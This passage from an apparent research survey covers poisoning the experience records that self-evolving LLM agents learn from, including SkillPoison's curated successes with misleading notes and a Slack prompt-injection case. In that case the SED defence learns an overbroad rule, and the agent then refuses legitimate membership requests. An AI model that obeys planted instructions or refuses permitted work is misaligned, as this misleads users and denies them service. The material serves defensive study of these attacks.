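*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an attack with true records. The attacker cannot alter any run or its result, but selects 15 verified successes in which a particular habit helped and attaches notes attributing each success to that habit. The agent then writes a reusable skill that applies the habit where it does harm. The paper's headline success rate of 95.71% is the highest of six combinations of task and skill-writing software. The other five range from 17.86% to 73.68%.

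The notes mattered much more on some tasks than on others. In one test of language understanding, the attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 24%, and removing the notes raised it to 96%. Removing the step that chose and arranged successes from different kinds of task had the same effect. On a programming test, removing the notes raised accuracy only from 44.1% to 45.2%, below the 53.6% achieved without an attack.

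Developers can reduce this risk by separating what an issuer observed from what it concluded. Alpay and Alpay label each record with a type, such as observation, interpretation or generated text, and sign the label with the rest of the record. A learner could then use the action and the outcome and ignore the commentary. But honest commentary often explains when a method applies, and the learner needs that information to avoid a rule that is too general. This approach also would not help against the selections in *MemForm*.

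### A security policy that learned too much from a real attack

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, give an example of a wrong lesson drawn from an accurate record that was graded correctly. They studied SED, a defence that uses a language model to judge which of an agent's runs were harmful and writes security rules from those runs. In a simulated Slack workspace, a hidden instruction in a document told the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the run harmful. SED should have learned not to change memberships at the request of an untrusted document, but it often wrote a broader rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

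Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, over ten runs of five tasks. After a single attack, it completed 18 (36%) and refused at least one request in every run. In a second set of ten runs it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Performance on unrelated tasks did not fall. SED still blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the original attack, so a developer who tested only whether it stopped attacks would have missed the failures on legitimate requests.

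The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 all resisted it, so SED had no harmful run to learn from. More direct attempts to deceive SED also failed. For instance, forged audit logs and receipts did not fool its judge in any of ten tests.

The same problem can arise without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful, and SED could then write a restrictive rule based on that mistake. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

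### Grading outcomes again

The direct remedy for a faulty grader is to check its results by other means. In the incident example, ten of the 30 recorded patch successes are false. If developers checked six of the 30, chosen at random, against the services' own logs, they would have a 93% chance of finding at least one false success. This small check could reveal a fault that every other defence missed, provided the logs still exist and show what happened.

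Correcting every record takes more work. Developers could count a patch as a success only if a second automated grader also passes it. If the second grader also passed half of the failed patches, but independently of the first, it would pass about five of the ten failures that the first grader passed. Patching's success rate would then be about 25 of 40, or 0.625, and the operator would roll back. If the second grader passed the same ten failures, the rate would stay at 0.75. It would have to reject at least three of the ten for patching to fall clearly behind rolling back.

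Requiring two graders to agree also discards more real successes. If each grader independently rejects 10% of them, the two together reject 19%. In RL, a second grader may not need to catch every error, because the models in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* stopped exploiting an error that produced reward only half the time, at random. But if the second grader always missed one particular wording, the policy could learn to use it.

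Independent graders can be hard to find. An easy substitute is to treat a model's most common answer as correct, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that rewards based on this method eventually rose sharply while performance fell. Wang and colleagues had several agents debate each lesson before storing it, which reduced their attack's success rate from 59.1% to 28.9% in mathematics and from 71.9% to 30.7% on tool requests. Many attacks still succeeded, even though nobody had adapted them to the debate.

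### Waiting for later outcomes

A patch that only hides error messages may look successful after five minutes and fail within a week, so a grader that judges it early may be wrong. Developers can record a provisional result and score the attempt later, when the grader has better evidence.

Waiting delays good lessons as well as bad ones. If a new tool really had raised patching's success rate to 0.90, an operator that waited through 50 more incidents before using it would have about ten avoidable failures. Later outcomes also have more possible causes. If 10% of repaired services broke again for unrelated reasons, the success rates for rolling back and patching would appear to be 0.63 and 0.45 instead of 0.70 and 0.50. Rolling back would still look better, but the gap would be smaller, and developers would need more records to be sure of it.

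Some errors never produce a visible failure. SED's broad rule prevented people from joining channels, and a refused request can look like successful protection until someone complains. Waiting would not help with *SkillPoison* either, because the 15 successes were real and would remain so.

### Trying a rule outside its original context

Developers can check whether a rule is too general by testing it in situations that its original records do not cover. Noor and Jiang built this test into SED. When SED proposes a rule, a language model writes eight legitimate requests that the rule might block. A program also checks whether the rule distinguishes a user's request from one in an untrusted document. If the rule is too broad, SED rewrites it up to twice, and each new version must still detect the original attack.

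The test raised the share of legitimate requests that the agent completed from 52% to 88%. It left 15 rules unchanged because they were already narrow enough, and it successfully narrowed nine of the other ten. Giving SED a single hand-picked legitimate example alongside the attack raised the share to 82%. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, the hand-picked example did better than the automatic test (72% against 60%). In some of the remaining failures, the agent refused even though the rule already made the right exception, so developers need to test the agent's behaviour as well as the rule's wording.

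Searching for a wider range of cases helped less against *OEP*, lowering the attack's success rate to 37.4% in mathematics, 27.4% on medical questions and 46.5% on tool requests.

Trials take longer when actions have real consequences and the results vary. Suppose the developers try patching on ten low-risk incidents and adopt it only if at least eight patches work. If patching's true success rate is 0.50, they will wrongly adopt it about 5% of the time. But if the rate is 0.75, they will reject it 47% of the time, so ten trials are too few. Low-risk incidents may also differ from serious ones, and no set of trials covers every situation. The developers also need a sound grader, since the faulty test would score half of the failed trials as successes.

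### Releasing a new policy in stages

Developers can also limit the damage from a wrong lesson by giving the new policy only some of the work. If the operator patched a random tenth of incidents and rolled back the rest, the wrong choice would cause about one extra failure in 50 incidents, instead of the ten it would cause if the operator patched them all. Random assignment also makes the comparison fair, because neither action gets only the easy cases. If patching did worse, the developers would restore the old policy.

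Patching a smaller share of incidents makes the comparison take longer. If the true rates were 0.70 for rolling back and 0.50 for patching, it would take about 280 incidents, 28 of them patched, for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance. For a rare type of incident, that could take years. The comparison would also fail if a shared faulty test gave rates of 0.75 for patching and 0.70 for rolling back, because the developers would then extend the release.

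Restoring the old policy does not undo the failed patches, and a staged release can miss harm confined to a few tasks. For example, an early group of users who never changed channel memberships would have noticed nothing wrong with SED's new rule.

### Reducing trust after errors

Developers can check some of each trusted issuer's records and reduce that issuer's weight when they find mistakes. This works well when one issuer is less accurate than the others, but not when they all share a grader. For example, if checks show that a third of every issuer's recorded patch successes are false, all ten weights fall by the same amount and the weighted average is still 0.75.

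For a shared error, it is better to correct the result than to distrust the issuers. If the grader passes failures at rate ρ⁺ and rejects successes at rate ρ⁻, the true success rate is

(recorded rate − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

With a recorded rate of 0.75, ρ⁺ = 0.5 and ρ⁻ = 0, this gives the correct value of 0.50. The estimate of ρ⁺ can be rough, since even 0.2 would give 0.69, just below the rate for rolling back. The developers must know that the error affects only patches, because applying the same correction to rollbacks would lower their rate too.

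Cai and colleagues also treated the two error rates separately and built two corrections for GRPO. Both improved training with artificial and real grader errors, and one was more stable when errors were frequent. An appeals process estimates during training how often the grader rejects correct answers. It does not estimate the false-positive rate, the one that matters in the incident example, so developers would also need to check accepted answers.

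An error rate measured before training may change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that withstood one kind of attack in testing, but the policy learned to exploit it during RL. They also cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models but still produced better policies. Developers therefore have to keep measuring errors on the policy's latest outputs.

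Scores based on past accuracy also create bad incentives. An issuer that records difficult or unfamiliar incidents will probably make more mistakes than one that reports only routine cases, and so lose influence. An attacker can submit accurate routine records until its score is high and then add a few false ones about a rare failure. Developers can keep a separate score for each type of incident, but they may have too few checked outcomes to score the rare types.
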